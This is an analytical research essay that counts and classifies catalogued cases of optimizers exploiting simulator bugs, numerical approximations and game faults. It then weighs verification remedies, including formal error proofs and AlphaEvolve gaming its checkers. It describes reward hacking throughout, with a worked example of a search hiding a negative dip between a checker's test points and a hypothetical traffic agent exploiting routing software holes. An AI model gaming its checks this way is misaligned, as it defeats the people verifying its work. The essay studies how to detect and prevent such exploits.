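Lehman and colleagues compiled the oldest catalogue by sending a call to digital evolution mailing lists and choosing 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are usually first-hand. The organizers call it a "greatest hits" collection, and it covers only evolutionary searches.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains the broadest catalogue, *Specification Gaming Examples*. Krakovna started it in 2018 with 30 examples, mostly from earlier lists, and anyone can submit more through a form. Each entry has a short summary, and most link to a source, such as a research paper, a tweet or a YouTube video. The counts below use a copy with 62 entries, the newest from 2021. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna cites over 70 examples,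 so the counts probably miss a few later examples.

The newest catalogue, *AI Finds A Way*, contains 26 anecdotes, of which 16 are new and ten come from public sources. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers in all areas of AI for stories in which a system surprised its creators, and approached some people directly because they had told such stories before.

These catalogues share contributors and cases, so adding their three totals would count many cases twice. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organize the first and co-wrote the newest with Krakovna. At least 17 of the 62 entries in Krakovna's list describe behaviour that also appears in the 2018 collection, and six of the 26 newer anecdotes were already on the list.

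The catalogues also divide their material differently. Lehman and colleagues describe the twitching swimmers, the corner-knocking jumpers and the vibrating soft robots in one anecdote, while Krakovna gives each its own entry. But Krakovna's list groups four separate hide-and-seek behaviours in one entry. There is no natural unit to count, and the choice affects the result.

### Which cases depend on a simulator error

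A case belongs in the count if an optimizer found the behaviour in a simulator or game and the high score seems to depend on an error in that program. This excludes about ten entries in Krakovna's list that take place in simulated physics but have a misstated objective. For example, a pancake-making robot threw the pancake as high as it could because its reward grew with the time the pancake spent off the ground. A four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back dropped the ball into a leg joint, where it could not fall to the floor, and wiggled along. Real robots could do both, so neither behaviour depends on a simulator error.

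The rule also excludes two well-known cases of evolved electronics. In one, a search for an oscillator produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In the other, a circuit needed a logic gate that was not connected to it. Both searches tested physical circuits, so there was no simulator to exploit.

OSCAR-6, a robot arm in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, shows that a simulator can have a bug without the optimizer exploiting it. A change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution then took five times as long to reach the target. The solution it found was to turn the elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, which swung the whole robot round. This solution did not depend on the bug, because a real arm with some friction in its base could turn the same way, much as a person can move a swivel chair by jerking.

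A simulated humanoid that moves without using its feet is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot's torso drops too low. A search for varied gaits then found one in which the robot falls over and pushes itself along with its hips. Dharna and colleagues describe this as exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but they do not identify a specific bug, and a person can also shuffle along the floor. Lehman and colleagues had classified a similar gait, in which a six-legged robot flips over and walks on its elbows, as an unexpected but valid solution. That description seems to fit both gaits better, so the count excludes them.

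The main count excludes two borderline artificial-life entries in Krakovna's list because neither involves simulated mechanics or mentions an explicit score. In Polyworld, a simulated ecosystem from 1994, a modelling approximation meant that giving birth required no energy, and one species lived largely by eating its own young. In a game about evolving creatures, the programmer had to remove a strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. The cause of that strategy is unknown.

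### Fifteen cases in simulated physics and learned simulators

Removing duplicates leaves fifteen entries, all in Krakovna's list. The table rates confidence in each assigned cause as high if someone ran a test that isolates the cause, medium if the account fits one cause clearly better than the others, and low if the label is little more than the most plausible guess.

| Case | Best-supported cause | Evidence | Confidence |
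|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stopped without braking | Implementation bug | Feldt traced a landing and found invalid numbers | High |
| Creatures that knocked their corners together | Implementation bug | Sims co-wrote the account, but the early code is unavailable | Medium |
| Game robots that climbed walls | Implementation bug | The developers blamed the engine but named no routine | Medium |
| Wall sensor that stayed on | Implementation bug | The researchers blamed their own environment | Medium |
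| Twitching swimmers | Numerical approximation | The integration method has a known energy error | Medium |
| Soft robots that sank into the floor | Numerical approximation | The mechanism is clear, but the published time-step rule differs | Medium |
| Carbon atoms at one point | Modelling approximation | Punch co-wrote the account, but the formula is unknown | Medium |
| Hide-and-seek, for box surfing | Modelling approximation | The forces account for the motion | Medium |
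| Cartwheeling cheetah | Modelling approximation, for the speed | Only estimates of force and energy | Low |
| Doom agent that stopped the fireballs | Learned-simulator error | The trick failed in the real game | High |
| Planners that exploit learned models | Learned-simulator error | A general observation, not one incident | Medium |
| Creature that left through the ceiling | Undetermined | A video and a short summary | – |
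| Walker with overlapping legs | Undetermined | A video and a short summary | – |
| Arm that moved the table | Undetermined | A user's report to the software's developers | – |
| Arm that forced its gripper open | Undetermined | The account omits how the gripper was locked or disconnected | – |

Errors in learned simulators are a kind of modelling approximation, but they have their own label here because they come from gaps in the data.

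The creature that left through the ceiling comes from a 2015 video by Jesús Higueras. A genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve a creature that clung to the ceiling, and scored each one by its average height. According to Krakovna's list, a bug in the physics engine let the creature snap out of bounds. The scoring rule rewarded this heavily because height outside had no limit, whereas a creature clinging to a ceiling 3 m up, for example, could score at most 3 points.

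This could be a coding error or a numerical approximation that let a fast body pass through a thin ceiling within one time step, as the ramp may have passed through a wall in hide-and-seek. Rerunning the simulation with a shorter time step would help tell the two apart, but no such test appears in the summary.

The walker with overlapping legs appeared in a 2019 video by Code Bullet, who makes films about machine learning. It ran in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, and moved by pushing one leg into the other and sliding along the ground. Krakovna's list attributes the motion to "phantom forces". These may come from a conflict between the engine's contact code, which pushes overlapping legs apart, and its joint code, which holds them together at the hip. A solver that stops early satisfies neither condition, and the leftover error could make the legs shake, which the feet could turn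 into forward motion.

Two tests would narrow down the cause. Running more solver iterations should weaken the effect if it is numerical. The second test is to repeat the motion in mid-air with gravity switched off. Forces between two legs of the same body cannot move its centre of mass, so if the walker still drifted, the engine would be creating momentum. If it stayed in place, the sliding would depend on friction with the ground, as the swivel chair's movement does.

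The wall sensor case is better documented. The researchers wanted an agent called R2D3 to stack two blocks so that one would keep touching a sensor on the wall. R2D3 instead learned to press an object against the sensor in a precise way that left the sensor active after contact ended. The researchers attribute this to a bug in the environment, and their explanation is stronger evidence than an outsider's because they knew what the sensor was meant to detect.

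In the moved-table case, a simulated arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table, and it moved the table instead. A real arm could do the same with a light table that wasn't fixed to the floor. The cause would then be the objective, which specified where the block should end up but not that the table should stay put. If the simulated table slid more easily than a real one, the cause would be a modelling approximation. If the designers meant to fix the table in place and forgot, the cause would be an implementation bug in the model file.

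The cause of the forced gripper case also depends on what the designers built. Ecarlat and colleagues used a search that collects many different behaviours to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper in its closed position. According to Lehman and colleagues, the arm swept quickly across the table and hit the box, and the impact forced the fingers open and around it. If disabling the gripper only cut the power to its motor, a real gripper might also open under a hard enough blow. If the fingers were supposed to be rigidly locked, the simulation wrongly let them move.

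### Nine cases in games

Seven further entries in Krakovna's list involve faults, or possible faults, in games, and Dharna and colleagues add two.

| Case | Likely location of the fault | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, luring Coily off the edge | Game | The manual contradicts the behaviour, and players knew a similar trick | Medium |
| Q*bert, round that never ends | Game | A player reproduced it on a real console | High |
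| Strategy game that crashes | Game | A crash is a fault whatever triggers it | Medium |
| Minecraft, item that does not exist | Game | The researchers explain how to trigger it | Medium |
| Montezuma's Revenge, treasure room | Game or emulator | A summary that calls it a bug | Low |
| Ice hockey, vanishing opponent | Game or emulator | A summary that calls it a bug | Low |
| Sonic, passing through walls | Game or emulator | A short summary | Low |
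| Montezuma's Revenge, returning key | Undetermined | The key may return by design | – |
| StarCraft II, leaving the battlefield | Undetermined | Two programs interacted in an unexpected way | – |

The crashing strategy game shows how a fault with no obvious benefit can become useful. The researchers were evolving computer opponents, and those that lost a game were more likely to be removed from the population. Several developed ways to crash the game before they could lose. In ice hockey on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a program called PlayFun was about to lose when it made an opposing player disappear, forcing a draw.

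In Montezuma's Revenge, a search algorithm called Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that let it stay in the treasure room and collect points without limit, when the game should have moved it to the next level. The emulator may be the cause, since the emulated version is known to differ from the original in another respect. Another agent made a key in the same game reappear. Krakovna's list attributes this to a flaw in the emulator but adds that it may be an intentional feature. If it is intentional, there is no coding error, and the researchers chose a score that rewards collecting the same key repeatedly.

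The Sonic case comes from a 2018 contest run by OpenAI, in which agents scored by moving right through a level. One agent learned to slip through walls. Walls should normally stop the character, so this is probably a coding error. Only a comparison with the original console would show whether the error is in the game or the emulator, but either counts as a coding error here.

The Minecraft exploit depended on a display error. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears even though it hasn't been crafted and can't be used. The reward code counted this item, so the agent was rewarded for a crafting table it didn't have, and then could not make a pickaxe because that required the table. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained first on the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem.

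In StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, and the agents received the reward. The game and the training software may each have worked as intended and caused the problem only in combination. This case is hard to classify as a bug or a design oversight without a specification of who should control a unit outside that area.

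The entry on the online game Elite Dangerous involves an obvious fault but does not qualify, because its summary describes no search or score and so gives no sign that an optimizer was exploiting anything. Computer-controlled ships in the game acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently because a networking problem let them merge the properties of several weapons.

### How far the result depends on the labels

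On the best-supported labels, the 15 cases in physics and learned simulators divide into four implementation bugs, two numerical approximations, three modelling approximations, two learned-simulator errors and four undetermined cases. Seven of the nine game cases look like coding errors. With the four implementation bugs, that makes 11 coding errors in 24 cases, or 46%.

Small changes to the labels give a different answer. Krakovna's list describes the creature at the ceiling as having found a bug, and accepting that label brings the coding errors to five of 15 cases. If all seven game entries in the list also count as coding errors, including the returning key, the total is 12 of 22, or 55%. Coding errors are therefore a small majority if one relabels two doubtful cases and leaves out the two newer games.

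More generous and more cautious rules give a wider range:

| Rule for calling a case a coding error | Physics and learned simulators | With games |
|---|---|---|
| No serious alternative explanation | 2 of 15 (13%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Best-supported label | 4 of 15 (27%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Best-supported label, plus every undetermined case | 8 of 15 (53%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The cautious rule keeps only the aircraft and the wall sensor among the physics cases. It excludes the corner-knocking creatures because a coarse geometric approximation could have launched them, and the wall-climbing robots because their wiggle could have worked through a numerical error. Among the games, it keeps the two Q*bert exploits, the crashes and the Minecraft item.

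Counting every case that some published account calls a bug would raise the figure for physics even further, to about nine of 15. Those nine include the twitching swimmers, box surfing and the cheetah, three cases where other causes fit the evidence better.

Including or excluding games affects the count as much as the choice of labels does. Game faults are coding mistakes outside physics engines, so they should count towards an estimate of how often programmers make exploitable mistakes, but not towards one limited to physics engines. Leaving games out lowers the share from 46% to 27% on the best-supported labels.

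Changing what counts as one case has less effect. Counting each hide-and-seek behaviour separately excludes the endless running, which stems from a misstated objective, and adds the two ramp tricks as undetermined cases. Bugs then account for four of 17 cases, or 24%. Adding the two artificial-life entries to the original 15 cases instead would give the same fraction.

Approximations, including the learned simulators, account for seven of the 15 physics cases. They outnumber the bugs, but the four undetermined cases could reverse that order.

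### How wide the intervals are

Even with perfect labels, 15 cases could not determine the share precisely. Suppose they were a random sample from a large population of exploits, and five were bugs. A standard method, the Wilson interval, finds every underlying share p for which an observed share of 5/15 would not be surprising. The limits are the two solutions of

|5/15 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/15)

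The square root is the typical random variation in the observed share, and the factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The solutions are p = 0.15 and p = 0.58, so five bugs in 15 cases are compatible with bugs causing anywhere from about one in seven exploits to more than half of them.

| Count | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 15, best-supported labels | 27% | 11% to 52% |
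| 5 of 15, with the ceiling creature as a bug | 33% | 15% to 58% |
| 11 of 24, with games | 46% | 28% to 65% |
| 12 of 22, with the ceiling creature and all seven listed games | 55% | 35% to 73% |

All of these intervals include an even split between coding errors and everything else. They account for sampling error but not for uncertainty about the labels, and they assume that the cases are independent. Some are not: the twitching swimmers and the corner-knocking jumpers came from the same early simulator, and both Q*bert exploits came from the same cartridge. Related cases carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so intervals that accounted for this would be wider.

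A more basic problem is that the catalogue contains only cases that researchers noticed, found interesting and reported. These are not a random sample, and a confidence interval cannot correct for that.

### Other ways of sorting the cases

The compilers have also sorted their cases, but none of their schemes separates implementation bugs, numerical approximations and modelling approximations. The "unintended debugging" group in the collection by Lehman and colleagues has six anecdotes, which describe ten separate results. By the labels used here, only five of the ten are coding errors that raised a score, of which three are implementation bugs in a simulator and two are faults in a game. Two more are numerical approximations. The other three are the forced gripper, OSCAR-6's dead motor and a tic-tac-toe program that won by making its opponents run out of memory.

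Lehman and colleagues put the carbon clusters under misspecified fitness functions, not in that group, because the energy model served as the score. This is reasonable, but the model was also the simulator, so anyone who classifies simulator faults and scoring faults separately has to choose one category for the case.

Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of the reward from exploits of the environment, and acknowledge that the distinction is fuzzy. They sort cases partly by how researchers fixed them. They count the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield as exploiting the environment because the researchers changed the battlefield's boundary. They say the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting the reward if the researchers had penalized it instead. Sorting by remedy is useful to someone who wants to know how a problem was solved, but the cause of a problem doesn't depend on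 which fix researchers later chose.

Krakovna has also used the list to separate poorly designed rewards from incorrectly implemented ones. The boat that circles in a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing its race belongs to the first kind, and the endless Q*bert round to the second. This distinction is closer to a classification by cause, since it depends on whether a program departs from its design. But it has no obvious place for twitching swimmers, whose simulator probably implemented its design correctly and still produced wrong results.

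### How a case reaches a catalogue

The catalogues favour good stories. Lehman and colleagues left out 58 of the 90 submissions they received. The call by Dharna and colleagues invites "exciting, amusing, worrisome, and/or insightful contributions" and includes a sample anecdote to show how surprising they should be. Atoms clustered at a single point or a robot that walks up a wall make a better anecdote than a gait that is 10% too fast because the simulated motors are too strong.

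Errors that produce impossible motion are also easier to recognize, which could inflate the share of bugs in the count. Excluding the learned simulators, the table has four implementation bugs and three modelling approximations, so bugs make up 57% of those seven cases. If an exploit of a bug were five times as likely to be catalogued as an exploit of an approximation, the three approximation cases would represent 15, and bugs would make up only four of 19, or 21%. The factor of five is invented, but nobody has measured the real one.

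The catalogues contain some evidence of this bias. Idealized motors and missing delays made policies fail on the real Minitaur, yet none of the 15 physics cases is primarily about either problem. Krakovna's list includes the Minitaur, but for dropping the ball into its leg joint.

The catalogues also omit the missing contact penalty and the uneven foot friction in the standard MuJoCo tasks, perhaps because no one noticed an agent exploiting them. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers tend to fix a bug and continue with the experiment without publishing the surprise. A simple coding mistake takes an afternoon to fix and may go unrecorded, whereas an approximation that is hard to fix might become the subject of a paper. The catalogues can therefore undercount both coding mistakes and modelling errors, though unnoticed modelling errors are probably the larger gap in the physics cases.

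Seven of the 15 physics cases came to Krakovna's list through the 2018 collection. Those seven include three of the four implementation bugs and both numerical approximations. Among the other eight, the wall sensor is the only case whose best-supported label is a bug. Evolutionary searches might really exploit bugs and numerical approximations more often, since they often start from random bodies and movements that strain a simulator. The pattern might equally reflect who was asked for examples, since those people had spent years telling each other stories about evolution finding bugs.

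Games are probably overrepresented. Dharna and colleagues note that games are popular for testing algorithms because they take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time. Researchers run many long searches on a popular game, and each search is a chance to find a fault. Old games also have manuals and devoted players, who helped establish the cause of the Q*bert exploits, while a robotics group's private simulator has neither. The nine game cases therefore reflect what researchers like to train on more than how often programs contain exploitable faults.

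Finally, many labels come from descriptions of a case rather than a diagnosis of its cause. The surviving record describes a test that isolates the cause for only two of the 15 physics cases, the aircraft and the Doom agent. In the others, a loose description can become more definite as one writer summarizes another. Krakovna's list attributes the walker with overlapping legs to a "quirk" of Box2D. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites an article by Krakovna and colleagues for what appears to be the same walker. It calls the cause a "simulator bug", though nobody seems to have tested the engine in the meantime.

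Mistakes can spread in the same way. Krakovna's list repeats the original explanation of the first Q*bert exploit, that the agent earns an extra life from points, although the game's manual contradicts it. Checking the manual was enough to correct this account, but most of the physics cases have no equivalent document.

The catalogues also do not record how many searches ran without finding an exploit, or how many of the simulators had bugs that no optimizer used. Even a perfect classification of their cases therefore could not show how likely a given bug or approximation is to be exploited. To estimate that, researchers would have to log every suspicious high score from a defined set of experiments and test each for its cause.

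## What the counts imply for verification effort

The catalogued cases do not show whether coding errors cause most exploits. Even if they did, that would justify putting most verification effort into checking code only if an hour spent on code prevented about as much trouble as an hour spent on anything else. That depends partly on which problems each kind of check can remove.

### Remedies and their limits

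| Cause | Main remedies | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug | Testing, fuzzing, proof that the code matches its design | Errors in the design |
| Numerical approximation | Smaller time steps, energy audits, proved error bounds | Wrong or missing equations |
| Modelling approximation | Measurement, stated uncertainty | Behaviour outside the measured range |
| Fault in the simulated program | Repairs to the game, rules about which points count | Faults nobody has found yet |
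| Misstated objective | Review of the scoring, trial searches | Aims that nobody wrote down |

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Xiao and colleagues found 5,932 failing inputs this way, so the method works on physics engines. The newer studies by Li and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues start from failures that have already occurred. None of this work shows that an engine is free of further faults. A useful addition would be an optimizer that scores states by how badly the engine violates conservation of energy, since it would look for faults the way later optimizers will.

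A very strict code check can still leave the main problem in place. Before training anything, Singh compared the rebuilt learned simulator with the released code and found no difference in the outputs, the training losses or the gradients that adjust the network. The policies trained in the rebuilt simulators still failed, in large part because the recording contained no falls.

The easiest check for numerical errors is to rerun the simulation with a smaller time step. An energy audit, which is more general, adds up the work done by the motors, subtracts losses such as friction, and flags any body with more energy than that. This would have caught the twitching swimmers and the vibrating soft robots. It would have missed the cartwheeling cheetah, whose motors could supply the energy, and box surfing, where the force on the agent does enough work to account for the motion. A momentum audit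 would flag box surfing, but it would also flag the agents' ordinary movement, since they never push off the floor.

Measurement reduces modelling errors, and a simulator can attach an uncertainty estimate to predictions that remain doubtful. Singh tested one such estimate, the spread between five predictions of the robot's motion. It ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 17 times the predicted one. Such an estimate can steer a policy away from the worst predictions, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will stay within certain limits.

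The measurement also has to match how policies will use the simulator. The simulators that Singh trained to predict a single step were more accurate than the others one step ahead, but their error after two seconds was 2.6 times as large. The policies learned from two seconds of predicted motion at a time, so a team that checked only the next step would have chosen the worse simulator.

Getting the score right can take longer than any of this. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a mathematics project that used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the ones that score best. The goal was to find a function whose value falls as a geometric procedure removes singularities, such as sharp points on a surface. Revising the scoring program until it matched this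 goal took more time than any other part of the project. Much of the work was deciding at which stages the value had to fall, and proving that the scoring code had no bugs would not have settled that.

### Gaps between the points a checker tests

AlphaEvolve has also exploited numerical approximations in the programs that check its answers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes trying it on 67 mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon". This arose partly because some checkers tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold at every point. Terence Tao, a coauthor, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that the system was "extremely good" at finding such exploits, including ones that relied on overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions.

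A small invented example shows how a search can do this. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Consider

f(x) = (x − 0.42)(x − 0.48)

A function that equals 0.0016 at 0.4 and 0.5 but −0.0009 at 0.45 passes a check for negative values that tests no points between 0.4 and 0.5. A search rewarded for negative values can multiply the function by 1,000, which keeps every tested value positive and deepens the dip to −0.9. Testing every 0.01 would catch this function, but the search could then move to a narrower dip between the test points.

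A proved bound on the function's slope lets the checker cover the points between tests. If the slope is never steeper than L and the test points are h apart, every point is within h/2 of a tested one, so the function can drop at most Lh/2 below the nearest tested value. For f, the steepest slope is 1.1 and the test points are 0.1 apart, so the checker should require a value of at least 1.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.055 at every test point. f fails this check, and multiplying it by 1,000 does not help because the required margin grows by the same factor.

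The stricter rule also rejects some valid answers. The function (x − 0.45)² is never negative, but it fails the same test because its value at 0.4 is only 0.0025. Adding test points shrinks the margin but takes more computing time. Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar trade-off on another problem, where they could use a fast checker with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which let invalid answers through, or a slower one with exact fractions.

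A rigorous check need not lower the result much. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry libraries accumulated errors over thousands of operations and often failed. The researchers instead divided space into small cells, moved the shape in very small steps, and counted only cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. The guaranteed volume was 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84, and was still larger than the estimated volumes of the two previous designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

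It also matters whether a tolerance makes a check stricter or looser. In a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, the checker required the whole stack's centre of mass to lie behind the edge by a small margin. The evolved program left twice that margin. For blocks higher up, however, the same checker allowed imbalances of the same size, so a search could have gained that much extra overhang at every level.

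### A spring with a proved error bound

For one simulated system, the block on a frictionless spring that explained the twitching swimmers, a computer has checked a proof of the total numerical error. Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, used Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Their C program starts the block at position 1 with no speed and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32 of a time unit, which is about five full swings. With position q, speed p and step h, it computes

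new q = q + hp − (h²/2)q

new p = p − (h/2)(q + new q)

This method is called leapfrog. The proof treats its two sources of error separately. Discretization error is what leapfrog would get wrong even with perfect arithmetic, and rounding error comes from storing numbers in single precision. For each source, Kellison and Appel first bound the error that one step can add. They then show that each later step can enlarge an existing error by a factor s of at most 1.0000038. After 1,000 steps the error is therefore no larger than

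error per step × (1 + s + s² + … + s^999)

The bracket comes to about 1,002, which gives these guarantees:

| Source | Most that one step can add | Most after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discretization | 0.0000305 | 0.0306 |
| Rounding | 0.00000014 | 0.00014 |
| Both | 0.0000307 | 0.0308 |

Discretization allows more than 200 times as much error as rounding, so higher precision would be wasted effort here. A further proof shows that the C program performs exactly the arithmetic that the error analysis assumes. This proof took only 47 lines for 21 lines of C, because separate theorems cover the mathematics of the errors.

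The proven bound is valid but larger than the actual error. Leapfrog makes the block swing about 0.004% too fast, which adds up to an error of roughly 0.0013. Rerunning the program with a smaller step would estimate the error more closely than the proof does, but Kellison and Appel point out that such estimates come with no guarantee.

The same proof would be impossible for forward Euler. With this step size and number of steps, it multiplies the block's energy by about 2.65, too much for the result to stay within 0.0308 of the true value. Trying to prove such a bound for Sims's first simulator would have revealed the source of the swimmers' free energy before they evolved to use it.

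The theorem covers one spring, one starting position and one step size, but an optimizer could change the motion. A spring that swings ten times as fast behaves, at the same step size, like the original spring with a step ten times as long. The bound on discretization error is proportional to the cube of the step size, so it becomes 1,000 times larger, about 0.03 per step. After 1,000 steps the bound exceeds 30, which guarantees nothing for a block that moves between −1 and 1. To protect against exploits, a proof has to cover the fastest motion the simulator allows, or the simulator has to prevent motion the proof doesn't cover.

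The proof also assumes a frictionless spring. If a real spring lost 1% of its amplitude on each swing, its amplitude would fall by about 5% after five swings, more than the total numerical error the theorem permits. Kellison and Appel leave uncertainty in the model to future work.

### The cost of proving a wave simulation

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, had already carried out a larger proof of this kind for a C program that simulates a vibrating string. The program stores the string's height at evenly spaced points and repeats one rule:

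next height = 2 × height − previous height + a × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × height)

Here a is the square of the distance a wave travels in one time step, measured in grid spacings. That distance has to stay below one spacing, or the scheme becomes unstable.

The rounding error was the surprising part. A simple analysis lets the possible error double at every step, starting from about 2^−53. On that analysis, the error could be as large as the wave itself after 53 steps. In fact much of the error cancels. Boldo and colleagues proved that after k steps the rounding error at any point is at most

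78 × 2^−53 × (k + 1)(k + 2)

After 1,000 steps, the bound on rounding error is less than 0.00000001. The discretization error provably shrinks in proportion to the squares of the time step and the grid spacing. But the bound on rounding error grows as the time step shrinks, because covering the same period takes more steps. Below some step size, further refinement therefore loosens the bound on total error.

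Two correct error analyses do not show that the program matches them. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011), an account of the same project, explains that the code could still read outside an array. The researchers therefore added comments stating what the program should compute, and a tool turned these into 150 statements to prove. Automatic provers proved about 90% of the statements about safe execution and about half of the rest. The finished proof rules out overflow and invalid numbers, so an exploit like the NaN in Feldt's braking simulator could not occur in this program.

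Verifying a program of a few dozen lines took several person-months. The Coq files contain more than 16,000 lines, some of them generated automatically, and the detailed proof on paper is about 50 pages long. Boldo and colleagues call the effort "huge, if not frightening" and had no plans to repeat it for arbitrary equations.

The guarantee still depends on the exact solution being smooth, the compiler and processor working correctly, and the function that supplies the string's initial shape behaving as described. It also relies on a lemma, about the sign of certain quantities, that is proved only on paper. Boldo and colleagues explicitly say they do not address whether the wave equation describes the physical system. A real string has some stiffness, but the guaranteed accuracy is for simulating a string with none.

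Later work has extended the approach. Appel (2024), a research poster, applies the layered method to Jacobi iteration and Cholesky decomposition, which are used to solve systems of linear equations like those in physics engines. *Shock with Confidence* (2025) concerns formal proofs for solvers of hyperbolic equations, which include the wave equation. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) uses a different proof checker.

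No published proof appears to cover a whole physics engine with contact and friction. Contact is a serious obstacle because the wave proof requires a smooth solution, and the spring analysis requires forces to change at a limited rate as the state changes. Friction on a sliding foot can reverse instantly when the foot changes direction. Soft contact changes less abruptly, but a stiff floor makes the error bounds large. For now, proofs are more realistic for small parts of an engine, such as a collision routine or the code that reads a sensor.

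### From a share of cases to a share of effort

Suppose a robotics group knows exactly how many exploits it will encounter in a year and how much staff time they will take up. All the figures are invented.

| | Coding errors | Modelling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits per year | 60 | 20 |
| Noticed in simulation | 57, at 4 hours each | 4, at 40 hours each |
| Noticed only on the robot | 3, at 100 hours each | 16, at 100 hours each |
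| Total cost | 528 hours | 1,760 hours |

Coding errors cause 75% of the exploits but only 23% of the cost, because the group notices most of them early, in simulation.

Cost alone does not settle where effort should go either. What matters is how much of it the effort removes:

hours saved = number of exploits × average cost × share prevented

Spending 200 hours on testing would save 264 hours if it prevented half of the coding exploits, and spending the same time on motor measurements would save 880 if it prevented half of the modelling exploits. But the measurements might miss the equation behind the exploits. If they prevented less than 15% of the modelling exploits, they would save less time than the testing, and the group would do better to test its code, even though it loses over three times as many hours to modelling errors.

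The balance between testing code and measuring hardware changes again for the developers of a shared engine. If 50 groups would each run into the same bugs, the same 200 hours of testing would save 13,200 hours in total. Measurements of one robot's motors help only the groups that own that robot. An engine's developers can therefore have good reason to concentrate on code while most of their users should be measuring hardware. For example, MuJoCo 2.0 reported contact forces as zero, and this one fault affected everybody who trained on those versions of the ant.

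Some real bugs do no measurable harm. In the released training code for the learned robot simulator, Singh found that 352 of 9,961 training samples joined the end of one recorded episode to the start of another. Across 32 comparisons, this fault made no model worse and improved nine. It was still worth fixing because it can let test data leak into training. But counting bugs would give it the same weight as the NaN that ruined Feldt's experiment.

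The share of cases due to each cause is also an imperfect guide to where verification effort should go, because it depends on how much checking people have already done. If programmers test code heavily but rarely measure motors, few coding errors will survive to be exploited. The share of bugs would then be low because of the testing, and cutting the testing would raise it. The catalogues don't report how much checking each simulator had received.

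A group with no other information could reasonably use the shares of documented cases to decide what to check first, since optimizers can at least find an error they have exploited several times. But even the best-supported shares are so uncertain that modest knowledge of how much time the group's own checks take should outweigh them. A log of the hours spent on each suspicious result would soon be more useful than the catalogues.

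This calculation is unnecessary for very quick checks. A test for invalid numbers takes minutes to write, and rerunning the best policy at half the time step takes no longer than two ordinary runs. The choice is harder when the next check would take weeks.

### Whether the bug is the real problem

Krakovna and colleagues object to sorting exploits by cause at all. They argue that simulator bugs are relevant to systems deployed in the real world, where there is no simulator, because the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction". The designer of the walker with overlapping legs made a false assumption about the simulated physics, and the agent exploited it. They compare this with a system that optimizes real traffic. Its designers might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable agent might find one.

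Repairing faults one at a time may never be enough if the search keeps finding new ones. In the carbon cluster case, the physicists repaired the fault that let atoms share a point, and the next search violated a different physical law. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a simulator that has not been exploited so far may still be exploited by a better optimizer.

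An engineer needs to know which kind of assumption is false, because a remedy for one kind would leave the others in place. In the traffic example, a bug in the routing software calls for fuzzing or a proof about that software. If the planning model wrongly assumes that every driver follows the suggested route, only observations of drivers will reveal the mistake. If the score counts delays on main roads but ignores side streets, somebody has to change the score.

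The cause also affects whether deployment reveals the exploit. A gait that depends on a collision bug stops working on a real robot, so comparing simulated and real performance exposes it. The same comparison would not expose the traffic agent, because its attack would keep working on real routing software. Its designers would have to notice that it achieved short delays in a way they would never have permitted.

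The objection is strongest for assumptions that nobody has thought of, because designers cannot choose a remedy for an unknown cause. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. The transferability function of Mouret and colleagues is a modest step in that direction. It favours behaviour similar to what has already worked on the robot, but this also makes the optimizer avoid unfamiliar solutions, including good ones.

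### World models in guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal proof from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

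The world model has the same role here as the wave equation in the proof by Boldo and colleagues, but now whoever does the proof must also check that the model fits reality. The model has to include everything that matters for safety and represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. A learned model with error estimates like those in Singh's audit would not meet that standard.

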